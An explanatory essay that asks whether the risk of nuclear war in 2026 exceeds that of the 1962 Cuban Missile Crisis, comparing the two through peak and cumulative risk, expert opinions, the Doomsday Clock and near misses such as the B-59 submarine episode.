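# Is the risk of nuclear war higher now than in the Cuban Missile Crisis? What experts and the historical record can show

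## The crisis of October 1962 and the confrontation of 2026

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over nuclear missiles that the Soviet government had secretly sent to Cuba. The acute phase of the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days. Many historians hold that the two countries never came closer to nuclear war, and officials tend to invoke the crisis when they want to convey how dangerous a later moment is. In October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Joe Biden said that the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon since Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis. In late November 2026 a Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyansky, warned that nuclear war was "inching closer". In an interview released a day earlier, the American envoy Jared Kushner had relayed President Vladimir Putin's assurance that he did not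 intend to use nuclear weapons. *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO* (Lemon, 2026) reported both statements.

Such comparisons mostly concern great-power nuclear war, in which one major nuclear-armed state uses nuclear weapons against another or its allies. A single Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine would not count, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and belongs to no nuclear alliance, but it could lead to a great-power nuclear war.

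### Deterrence, escalation and the classes of weapon

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from an act by making the opponent expect more harm than benefit from it. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of retaliation. That threat works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back, which is one reason the United States and Russia keep part of their arsenals on submarines. When two states can each absorb an attack and still destroy the other, neither gains by striking first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. A state can also extend deterrence to its allies, as the United States does through NATO, the alliance of North American and European countries. A threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on oneself, because the protector has to put its own cities at risk to defend another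 country.

A conflict escalates when it becomes more violent, spreads to a wider area or draws in additional means of fighting. Nuclear escalation occurs when a dispute or conventional war leads to the use of nuclear weapons, or when limited nuclear use widens. A government may escalate deliberately, to avoid defeat or to frighten the other side into stopping. It may also escalate unintentionally, when an ordinary military move looks like the start of something larger or when an officer acts without orders. The threat of retaliation can deter deliberate escalation but does much less to prevent mistakes.

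Strategic nuclear weapons can strike an enemy's homeland from far away, using intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched missiles or heavy bombers. Non-strategic nuclear weapons, also called tactical weapons, are meant for battlefield or regional use and usually travel on shorter-range missiles or smaller aircraft. Some are more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The classification can also depend on where a weapon is based. The main Soviet missile in Cuba had a range of about 2,000 kilometres, which made it a regional weapon in Europe but allowed it to reach Washington from western Cuba.

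### The thirteen days

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959 and soon turned to the Soviet Union for support. In April 1961 a force of Cuban exiles, trained by the American Central Intelligence Agency, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow him and failed. The United States continued to sponsor sabotage on the island and drew up plans for an invasion. In May 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided to deploy the missiles in Cuba, and historians have argued about his reasons ever since. He said he wanted to protect Cuba. Sceptics reply that Soviet troops and conventional arms could have done that at less risk, and they point to the nuclear balance. The United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and had just placed shorter-range Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which bordered it. Medium-range missiles in Cuba were a quick and cheap way to narrow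 the gap. Khrushchev may also have wanted leverage over Berlin, where he was trying to dislodge the Western powers. These motives are compatible, and most accounts now give him more than one.

Over the summer Soviet ships carried the missiles to Cuba with some 40,000 troops, while Soviet officials told the Americans that the shipments were defensive. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in the west of the island. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and President John F. Kennedy was told on the morning of 16 October. He gathered a group of advisers, later known as the ExComm, and they argued in secret for six days.

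Kennedy and his advisers could have protested but accepted the missiles, or approached Khrushchev or Castro in private. Several advisers at first preferred an air strike, but the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and bombing would have killed Soviet soldiers and risked Soviet retaliation in Berlin or Turkey. An invasion would have removed both the missiles and Castro, but it carried the greatest risk of war. A naval blockade would have kept out further weapons but not removed those already in Cuba. It appealed because it left the next move to Khrushchev and gave him time to think. Kennedy chose the blockade and called it a "quarantine", since a blockade is traditionally an act of war.

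Kennedy spent much of 22 October telling other leaders what he was about to announce, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *President John F. Kennedy Tells the World That Soviet Missiles Are in Cuba* (2026) describes their reactions. Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought the quarantine too weak and wanted immediate air strikes or an invasion. Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, also found it inadequate. Kennedy told them that immediate military action was impractical and reckless. His predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, supported the quarantine but did not believe that the Soviets would fire their nuclear missiles even if the United States invaded Cuba. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, promised support, advised against rashness and observed that Europeans had grown used to living close to enemy nuclear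 weapons. President Charles de Gaulle of France declined the offer of photographic evidence, while the Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, questioned the intelligence. These experienced leaders differed widely over how dangerous the missiles were and what it would be safe to do about them.

That evening Kennedy told the public about the missiles and demanded their removal. To deter their use, he said he would treat a missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States and would retaliate in full.

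The quarantine took effect on 24 October, and Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back, but work on the missile sites continued. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy, offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On 27 October, the worst day of the crisis, he publicly added a demand that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey. That day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American warships harassed a submarine without their crews knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the sites and then invade. That evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador. On 28 October Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's announcement that he would dismantle the missiles and ship them home. In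 return, the United States pledged publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove its missiles from Turkey.

### The war in Ukraine and the end of New START

The present confrontation has no such neat outline. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. It failed to take Kyiv, and the fighting settled into a long war for the south and east of the country. The United States and other NATO members have given Ukraine weapons, money and intelligence but have not sent their armies to fight. Ukraine, for its part, has learnt to strike far inside Russia with drones of its own, and it chooses many of its targets itself. Washington and Moscow therefore control the course of events less fully than a list of the two nuclear powers would suggest. (Castro gave both leaders similar trouble in 1962.)

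In November 2026 the United States was trying to mediate a peace. AsiaOne's *Russian missiles land in Poland, as Europe held military drills nearby* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump discussed the war with Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in China on 19 November, and that Kushner told European leaders Russia was "comfortable" with security guarantees for Ukraine resembling NATO's. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, ruled out even quasi-membership of NATO for Ukraine.

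New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, had expired earlier in the year, on 5 February 2026. The two countries signed it in 2010 and extended it in 2021 for five years, the only extension it permitted. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with each bomber counting as one warhead. It also provided for data exchanges and up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped because of the pandemic in 2020, almost six years before the treaty expired, and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty never covered non-strategic weapons. Kennedy and Khrushchev had no comparable treaty, since the first American–Soviet agreement to limit strategic arms dates from 1972.

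### Incidents between Russia and NATO states in 2026

During 2026, weapons from both sides in the war repeatedly entered the territory of NATO members. ABC News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania and Russian ship fires flares* (2026) reports that a NATO fighter shot down a stray Ukrainian drone over southern Estonia in May. The same month, a drone alarm sent the people of Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, to shelter and the country's president and prime minister to safe locations. In July, a Russian Kh-101 long-range cruise missile exploded in eastern Poland. In August, American officials told reporters that Russia might be growing more willing to approve provocations on NATO soil to test the alliance, according to CBS News' *U.S. intelligence agencies warn Putin could test NATO by authorizing provocative actions* (2026).

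On 13 September a Russian drone hit a railway line in Ukraine, near the Polish border, shortly after senior foreign officials had travelled along it. Two days later NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania, the first brought down in the country's airspace. It had flown there for about half an hour and was carrying an explosive device. The head of Lithuania's crisis centre said that it had probably come from Belarus, Russia's ally, but the authorities did not say whose it was. Denmark announced the same day that a Russian frigate had fired flares at one of its military helicopters over the Baltic Sea. The Russian ambassador accused the helicopter of dangerous and provocative manoeuvres, ABC News reported.

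The pace quickened in November. On the night of the 10th, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking ports and a refinery in north-western Russia. NATO scrambled jets, and all three Baltic states briefly told people to take shelter. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that one warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000.

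Early on 20 November three objects came down in south-eastern Poland, at Nowy Lipowiec, Rudnik and Mołodycz, without hurting anyone. Russia was bombarding Ukraine that night with more than 400 drones and 110 missiles, after Ukrainian strikes on the bridge that links Crimea to the Russian mainland. The Polish defence minister at first reported two missiles and a jet-powered drone, and Cole's *Russian missiles crash inside Poland* (2026) gave the same count that day. Prosecutors then established that all three were Kh-101 missiles. According to their preliminary findings, the missiles had been made that quarter at a plant in Dubna, near Moscow. The missiles spent about three minutes in Polish airspace, and two Swedish fighters tried to intercept them, as Notes From Poland (2026) reported in *Poland confirms three objects that struck its territory were all Russian missiles*.

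Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the incident an apparent "intentional provocation". One missile had fallen about 35 kilometres from an exercise in which European troops were preparing for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine. The timing and location are consistent with his reading, but missiles from a large salvo at western Ukraine can also cross the border because of faulty guidance or electronic jamming. Prosecutors have established whose missiles they were, but not whether anyone aimed them at Poland. On the same day, the head of British defence intelligence, Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, said he was confident that Russia was not actively seeking war with NATO and that he was more worried about "a significant miscalculation".

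Poland's formal options were limited to two articles of the NATO treaty. Article 4 lets a member call for emergency consultations, and Poland had used it the year before. Article 5 commits members to treating an armed attack on one as an attack on all. AsiaOne notes that all 32 members have to agree to invoke Article 5, and that their response does not have to be military.

The next day, 21 November, drones set fire to the Sparta II, a Russian cargo ship sailing from St Petersburg to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The ship is under American sanctions, and its owner handles logistics for the Russian defence ministry. The Korea Times' *Russian cargo ship ablaze in Baltic Sea after drone strike, crew evacuates* (2026) gives the Finnish account. The drones struck in international waters in the Gulf of Finland, the sixteen crew members took to lifeboats, and the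 burning ship then drifted into Finnish waters. Finland, a NATO member since 2023, led the rescue. Swedish combat aircraft flew patrols under Finnish command, Estonia sent a naval vessel, and the Finns suspected a Russian helicopter of briefly violating their airspace. Finland's military had detected a strike on a Russian warship in the same area a week earlier.

The Sparta II had left under tow by 23 November, according to Schuler's *Drone-Hit Russian Cargo Ship Leaves Finnish Waters Despite Sanctions Hold* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Confirms Ukraine Was Behind Drone Attack on Russian Cargo Ship* (2026) reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky acknowledged the following day that Ukraine had carried out the attack. The location of the strike remains in dispute. Finland and the governor of Russia's Leningrad region both placed it in international waters, while Bondarenko's *Законна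 ціль для нас* ("A legitimate target for us") (2026), for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, placed it in Russian waters. Norway, a firm supporter of Ukraine, urged caution over such operations. Polyansky accused some NATO countries of direct involvement in them.

### Other nuclear pairs

Four countries had nuclear weapons in 1962, with nearly all of them held by the United States and the Soviet Union, and nine countries have them now. China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, matters most among the newer powers. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. The most likely cause of a war between China and the United States is Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims and that Washington arms without a formal promise to defend it. If American forces intervened, two nuclear powers would be fighting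 each other directly, which Washington and Moscow have avoided in Ukraine. New START never applied to China, and Beijing has declined to join three-way talks, saying its arsenal is much smaller. But the three arsenals affect one another, because weapons that the United States adds with China in mind also threaten Russia. India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025, and a worse war between them could draw in China, which borders both.

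## What "higher risk" can mean

Calling the present the most dangerous time since the Cuban Missile Crisis is a weaker claim than calling it more dangerous than the crisis. Even specialists confuse the two. In August 2019 Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, wrote in *The Return of Doomsday* that "not since the 1962 Cuban missile crisis" had the risk of an American–Russian confrontation involving nuclear use been so high. The same day, Saradzhyan (2019), in *How High Is Risk of Nuclear War Between Russia and US?*, asked whether the risk was now higher than at the height of the Cold War and answered "Yes, it is," citing Moniz and Nunn's sentence.

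Their sentence compares 2019 only with the years after the crisis, so it does not support that answer. Suppose the risk was 10 units in October 1962, fell to 1 for the next half-century and rose to 2 by 2019. Moniz and Nunn would have been right, even though the risk in 2019 would have been a fifth of its 1962 level.

Many well-known warnings have the same form, including Biden's 2022 remark about Armageddon. *Nuclear Risks* (2025), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes another from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who spoke of nuclear danger "not seen since the height of the Cold War". Whether such a warning ranks the present above the crisis depends on its starting date. In May 2019 Renata Dwan, then UNIDIR's director, said that the risk of nuclear use was higher than at any time since the Second World War. That span includes 1962, so she ranked the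 present above the crisis. The Russian foreign policy expert Sergei Karaganov, whom Saradzhyan also cites, compared the present with the last twenty-five years of the Cold War, a period that began after the crisis.

### Peak risk and cumulative risk

A probability of nuclear war means little without a stated period of time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that war starts, given that it has not started yet. Peak risk is the highest hazard rate in a period, and cumulative risk is the chance that war starts at any time during that period. A short crisis can have a very high peak risk and still carry less cumulative risk than decades at a moderate hazard rate.

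If the hazard on a given day is h, the chance of getting through that day without war is exp(−h), where exp is the exponential function. To find the chance of getting through many days, one multiplies the daily chances together, which means adding the hazards in the exponent. The cumulative risk P over n days is therefore:

P = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

If the Cuban crisis carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, spread evenly over thirteen days, the risk was about 0.8% a day. A steady risk of 1% a year is about 0.00275% a day, so each day of the crisis would have been about 300 times as dangerous as a day at the steady risk. But over a longer period, the steady risk adds up to more. The chance of war would be less than 0.04% after thirteen days, 10% after about ten and a half years, and 47% after sixty-four years, the time between 1962 and 2026.

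Both percentages are invented, but the same arithmetic can be applied to the war in Ukraine. By early December 2026 the full-scale war had lasted almost 1,750 days, about 134 times as long as the thirteen-day crisis. If the risk of nuclear war had averaged 2.2% a year, the total risk would have matched that of a crisis with a 10% chance of nuclear war, although the average day would have been less than a hundredth as dangerous. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, points out that even a one-in-a-thousand annual chance "adds up", and by the formula it reaches 10% in about 105 years.

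In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the engineer Martin Hellman (2022) compared the hazard rate during the war in Ukraine with the long-run rate before it. He likened the world to someone playing Russian roulette who pulled the trigger once every fifteen years before the invasion and once a year during the war, a fifteenfold increase. He did not compare the war with the worst days of October 1962.

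Even the size of a peak depends on the period over which the risk is averaged. The crisis is conventionally dated to thirteen days, but an article republished by the Atomic Photographers Guild counts thirty-five, ending on 20 November. Spreading the same 10% over those days lowers the ratio from about 300 to about 110. If half of the 10% fell on 27 October, that day was nearly 2,000 times as dangerous as a day at 1% a year. Averaging the crisis over the whole of 1962 gives a ratio of only about ten. A claim that one time was more dangerous than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the comparison is between days, years or decades.

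### Which event, how much harm, and who knew what

People may also have different events in mind. The risk of a single nuclear detonation and the risk of great-power nuclear war can move in opposite directions. On the fiftieth anniversary of the crisis, the British astronomer Martin Rees (2012) judged that the threat of annihilation by tens of thousands of hydrogen bombs was "in abeyance", but that the risk of a regional power or terrorists using a smaller arsenal was "higher than ever".

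The two risks are still connected. The chance that nuclear use in Ukraine leads to great-power nuclear war is the chance of such use multiplied by the chance that it then spreads. If the chance of use is 2% and the chance of spreading is 10%, the chance of great-power nuclear war by this route is 0.2%. Moniz and Nunn believed that any nuclear use would "almost certainly" lead to further escalation. For someone who shares that belief, the difference between the two risks is small.

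Some people define risk as probability multiplied by harm, so an unlikely catastrophe can outweigh a more likely but smaller disaster. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths means 100 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths means 100,000. Saradzhyan notes that on this definition the consequences would have been worse in the 1980s, when the American and Soviet arsenals were at their largest.

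A nuclear war in 1962 might have been worse for the Soviet Union than one today would be for Russia, while for the United States a war today could well be worse. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, puts the American arsenal in 1962 at about 27,000 weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,000. He writes that in a first salvo the Americans could have launched about 3,000 weapons at the Soviet Union, and the Soviets about 250 at the United States. The world now has 12,187 warheads, according to *A New Nuclear Age* (Roberts, 2026), well under half the 1962 total. But Russia has roughly 1,500 strategic warheads deployed, about six times as many as the Soviet Union could have launched in that first salvo. Many of the bombs of 1962 were larger, which offsets some of the difference.

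Estimates also depend on what the person making them knows. Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at between one in three and even, but UnHerd, a British magazine, points out that he did not know about Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet submarine officer who talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Historians know about Arkhipov, but they also know that no war followed, and an estimate that used that fact would be zero. A useful estimate in hindsight has to include the facts that were hidden at the time but ignore the outcome.

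New evidence can make the past look safer as well as more dangerous. For example, records may show that a leader was privately willing to compromise. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* is sceptical about the comparison because much of what people now believe about 1962 comes from books and films. If the crisis was less dangerous than its reputation suggests, the present could be more dangerous than 1962 without being very dangerous. Historians have also spent six decades collecting documents and testimony about the crisis, while outsiders judge 2026 mainly from news reports and what governments choose to say. Some of today's worst moments and some of the reasons for calm may still be secret.

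### What the experts and officials were comparing

Sam Dudin of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, directly disputed Dwan's claim in *Risk of Nuclear Weapons Use Still Lower Than During Cold War*. He accepted that the risk had grown in recent years but listed five occasions when it had been higher: the Berlin crisis of 1958–61, the Cuban crisis, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983. In 1969 Mao Zedong and the rest of China's central leadership left Beijing because they feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Dudin noted that nobody had reported a national leader doing anything similar in recent years.

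Dudin was arguing about moments of peak risk, while Dwan's reasons were mostly slow changes: new weapons programmes, the erosion of arms control, new technologies and the spread of armed groups. Such changes can raise the risk a little every day, but they do not show that an ordinary day in 2019 was more dangerous than 27 October 1962. Because Dwan had said "at any time", Dudin's argument was stronger. She might still have been right that the risk in an average year had risen, which his five examples do not disprove.

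Dwan's words also changed as others repeated them. She called the risk of nuclear war "particularly high", but her comparison with the past was only about the use of nuclear weapons. The headline of Reuters' *Risk of nuclear war now highest since WW2* (2019) applied that comparison to nuclear war. Dudin treated the two as much the same and took most of his examples from confrontations between nuclear powers.

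The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American organisation that Moniz and Nunn chaired together, says in its article *From Risk to Resilience* that the risk "of a nuclear weapon being used" is higher than at any time since the Cuban crisis. That risk includes accidents and single detonations as well as great-power war, and the comparison leaves 1962 as the high point. The article introduces NTI's paper *Navigating Disruption in the Global Nuclear Order* (2025), which makes a similar statement after quoting Donald Trump's remark of September 2024 that "we are closer to World War III today than we've ever been". Trump's claim is much stronger and concerns a different event, but because the two appear on the same page, a reader could easily think NTI is confirming it.

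Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to President Obama, doubted that the risk had passed Cold War levels. He said American and Russian officials had much more contact than during the Cold War, so they were less likely to misread each other badly. This is a reason to expect a lower probability of accidental war, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried that a leader might deliberately use a nuclear weapon.

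In 2022, early in the full-scale war in Ukraine, a journalist asked six Cold War historians whether the moment was as dangerous as the worst moments of the Cold War. Four said it was less dangerous, one said it was equally dangerous in different ways, and one said it was more dangerous. History News Network's *Surveying Cold War Historians on the Likelihood of Nuclear War* names the six as Mary Elise Sarotte, Graham Allison, Sergey Radchenko, Melvyn Leffler, Michael Dobbs and Vladislav Zubok. They know the 1962 record well, so their answers carry some weight, but six people chosen by a journalist are not a representative sample of the profession.

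The historians were comparing the peak risk of each crisis, as they saw it at a particular date. Most found the Biden administration's caution reassuring. Sarotte also noted that Russia had taken no step like moving nuclear missiles closer to the West. Russia has since stationed nuclear warheads in Belarus, which borders three NATO members, and this somewhat weakens her point. Several of the historians worried that the crisis would last a long time. That worry is about cumulative risk, and it is consistent with ranking the risk at any single moment low.

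In August 2025, the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth wrote that Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, could be right in her recent claim that the world was "closer to the brink of nuclear annihilation than ever before". He granted that the danger might not be "as acute" as in 1962, but called it "much more diffuse, complicated and unpredictable". If the danger is less acute, Gabbard's phrase describes it poorly. The total risk can still be higher, even with a lower peak, if there are more ways for a war to begin. The four nuclear states of 1962 formed six pairs, and today's nine form thirty-six. Most of those pairs, such as Britain and France, carry no serious risk of war, but the risks from the others add up. Kluth's word "unpredictable" doesn't show that the danger is large, only that it is hard to estimate.

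A few people say without qualification that the present is more dangerous than the crisis was. Spiked's *From the Cuban Missile Crisis to Ukraine* (2022) quotes a former American assistant secretary of defence who said so in October 2022. His reason was that the 1962 crisis did not take place in the middle of a "hot war". On 3 December 2026 Pyotr Tolstoy, chairman of the foreign affairs committee of Russia's lower house of parliament, called the situation "much more dangerous" than the Cuban crisis and every other moment of tension with the West in the twentieth century. The Russian television channel Zvezda reported that he was reacting to an alleged transcript of a call between the French president and the British prime minister. He said that Western leaders were mistaking Russia's restraint for weakness, and that Russia had to be ready for the harshest response to a blockade of Kaliningrad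 or Crimea.

Tolstoy's claim directly compares the present risk of war between great powers with the risk at the peak of the 1962 crisis. He did not explain why such a war was now more likely. As a senior politician on one side of the dispute who wanted European governments to back down, he also had a reason to make the danger sound great, whatever he believed. His statement is therefore better evidence of what Moscow wanted those governments to hear than of the probability of war.

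### The Doomsday Clock

The risk of nuclear war appears higher now than in 1962 by the best-known measure of nuclear danger, the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, has published the Clock since 1947. Midnight stands for catastrophe. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight in October 1962. In January 2026 the magazine's Science and Security Board moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and it was still there in the Bulletin's November 2026 issue. The next announcement is due in January 2027.

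In *The Doomsday Clockwork*, Kennette Benedict (2017), a former director of the Bulletin, calls the Clock a metaphor and "not a forecasting tool". The board looks at past events and trends, including numbers of weapons, the state of the climate and what governments are doing about both, and reaches a judgement much as a doctor makes a diagnosis. The scale has no fixed unit. The artist who drew the first Clock put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye", and later settings have moved from there. No formula converts 85 seconds into a probability, so that setting does not mean the world is five times nearer to war than it was at seven minutes.

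Benedict says the Clock's hands did not move in October 1962 because too little was known at the time about the stand-off or how it would end. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, then decided the settings alone and explained them in a magazine that could not keep up with events changing by the hour. He next moved the hands in 1963, back to twelve minutes to midnight, after Washington and Moscow had agreed on a direct communications line and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Clock therefore never moved closer to midnight in response to the most dangerous days of the Cold War. In 2010, a hopeful year for arms control, the hands stood at six minutes, closer to midnight than during the crisis.

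The Clock also covers more threats than it used to. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists first took climate change into account in 2007, and its *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) lists the misuse of biotechnology and the potential threat of artificial intelligence beside nuclear war. Part of the movement from seven minutes to 85 seconds therefore reflects threats other than nuclear weapons, and the Bulletin publishes no separate nuclear setting to compare with the earlier one.

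Critics such as Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, object that the Clock is not accurate scientific forecasting. Benedict would agree, but the Bulletin has sometimes claimed more for it. According to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the board moved the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight in 2020 to warn that the world was in greater danger than ever before, including during the worst years of the Cold War. A metaphor without a fixed scale cannot support that comparison. The board may have had good reasons for its opinion in 2020, but the Clock's setting is not further evidence for it.

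Alexandra Bell, who runs the Bulletin and sits on the board, often hears the objection that things were surely worse in 1962. According to Roberts, she answers that after the Cuban crisis leaders made an effort to reduce nuclear threats that matched the danger, and that such an effort is "almost completely absent" today. Bell is concerned with what leaders do about the danger, and does not claim that a day in 2026 is more dangerous than 27 October 1962. A sharp peak followed by years of negotiation may add less to the cumulative risk than a lower level of danger that nobody is trying to reduce.

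Bell's argument makes sense as one about cumulative risk, but it does not answer the objection about the peak. It also relies on hindsight. Nobody in October 1962 knew that a test-ban treaty would follow within a year, just as nobody now knows whether the talks on Ukraine will lead to new limits on weapons. Her argument shows that the present is worse overall only if the risk today is fairly high and stays so for years. Bell gives reasons to fear that the risk will last, but she does not quantify it.

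### The disagreements that remain

If everyone were asked about the peak risk of great-power nuclear war, much of the dispute would go away. Dudin and four of the six historians rank the crisis or other Cold War moments higher, Kluth leans the same way, and Moniz, Nunn and NTI have not said otherwise. The former assistant secretary made the best case against them, which is that people in Ukraine are fighting a large war, with all the accidents, losses and temptations that go with it, while the leaders in 1962 were trying to stop one from starting. But American and Soviet forces confronted each other directly in 1962, and NATO has kept its armies out of Ukraine. Better definitions will not settle which situation is more likely to lead to nuclear war, because that depends on how wars between nuclear powers would begin.

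Cumulative risk leaves more room for disagreement because it depends on the future as well as the present. Two people could agree that the risk is now 2% a year and still differ widely about the total, because one expects a peace settlement in 2027 and the other expects ten more years of confrontation. They would also have to agree on whether to compare that total with the risk over the thirteen days of the crisis, the year 1962 or the whole Cold War, since each would give a different answer.

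Wolfsthal and his opponents disagree about how much American and Russian officials talk to each other. He saw more contact than in the Cold War. Moniz and Nunn, writing in the same year, called the lack of dialogue between the two sides' civilian and military professionals unprecedented even by Cold War standards, and Bell said in 2026 that the old routine of meetings on nuclear risk no longer existed. They may be counting different kinds of contact. Presidents and envoys can talk often, as they did in November 2026, while the officers and technical experts who would have to explain a false alarm hardly know each other.

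The hardest disagreement is about what would follow a single nuclear detonation in Ukraine. Anyone who thinks the war would almost certainly spread has good reason to treat every rise in the risk of nuclear use as a rise in the risk of great-power war. But those who think both sides would be frightened into stopping can accept NTI's warning and still believe that a war between Russia and the United States is much less likely than it was in 1962. There is no precedent for either view, because no country has ever used a nuclear weapon against an opponent that had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

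## How close the world came in 1962

Comparing today's risk with that of October 1962 requires some idea of how dangerous that month was. Because no nuclear war followed, the case for great danger rests largely on near misses, episodes that did not lead to nuclear use but that some people think easily could have. Calling an episode a near miss is always partly a claim about events that never happened. For example, the claim that a Soviet captain nearly fired a nuclear torpedo concerns both what he did and what he would have done if another officer had not been near him. It usually also includes an assumption about what the Americans would have done next.

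Documents and witnesses can show what the captain did, but they can only suggest the rest, for example through the orders then in force or how the same people behaved at similar moments. A sound case for a near miss therefore needs good evidence that the episode happened and a short, plausible path from it to nuclear use. The famous episodes of 1962 differ a good deal on both counts.

### The submarine B-59

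On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines, each with one nuclear torpedo, left the Kola Bay in northern Russia for Cuba. Their crews endured extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that collects declassified documents. On 27 October, American destroyers and aircraft cornered one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, which make a loud bang, to signal it to surface. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer Beale, recalled in 2002 that his crew resented being limited to practice charges and packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes so that the grenades would explode next to the hull.

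The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board and spoke to the Russian journalist Mozgovoi for *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would blast the Americans and die rather than disgrace the navy. According to Orlov, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. The popular version is simpler. In it, Savitsky believed that war had started and wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov refused his consent.

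Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the incident happened after B-59 had surfaced. He told the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012 that Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky could not get below at once because the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

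The National Security Archive (2022) points out that neither Ketov nor Orlov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Savitsky had died by 1997, when Arkhipov gave his only known public account, at a conference in Moscow. Arkhipov described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and more than 300 cannon shells being fired, and said that a commander in that position could have dived "instinctively" and assumed that he was at war. He did not mention an order to fire or his own part in stopping one. He was angry that the story had come out, and saw it as part of a plot to defame Soviet officers. Because he conceded this much while wanting to play the incident down, his account is fairly good evidence that something alarming happened.

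American deck logs confirm the chase, the practice charges and the surfacing on the evening of 27 October. The crew's testimony makes it likely that Savitsky spoke of using the torpedo, but it is much less certain how close he came to using it. Two other officers would have had to confirm his order, according to an article posted by the National Security Archive. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman suggests a chance of around 25%, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use the weapon. But counting two men's opinions does not give a probability, and his count leaves out Maslennikov and the sailors who would have had to carry out the order.

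### Two spy planes

The evidence for the two incidents in the air that day is much better, because American officials discussed both as they happened. Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2 near the North Pole, sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests, when the aurora borealis disoriented him and he strayed more than 300 miles into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him but could not reach his altitude. Two American F-102 fighters took off to escort him, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of ordinary ones because of the heightened alert. Maultsby ran out of fuel and landed at an isolated airfield in Alaska, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity* (2026).

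The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Hellman quotes, concluded that by then a pilot over Alaska could effectively decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Even with civilian control that weak, several more things had to go wrong before a war. The Soviet fighters would have had to follow Maultsby out and meet the F-102s, an American pilot to fire, and Moscow to mistake the explosion for the start of an attack. Soviet commanders could also have mistaken the U-2 for a bomber. Khrushchev told Kennedy the next day that such a mistake "might push us to a fateful step", though he may also have wanted to put some of the blame for the danger on the Americans.

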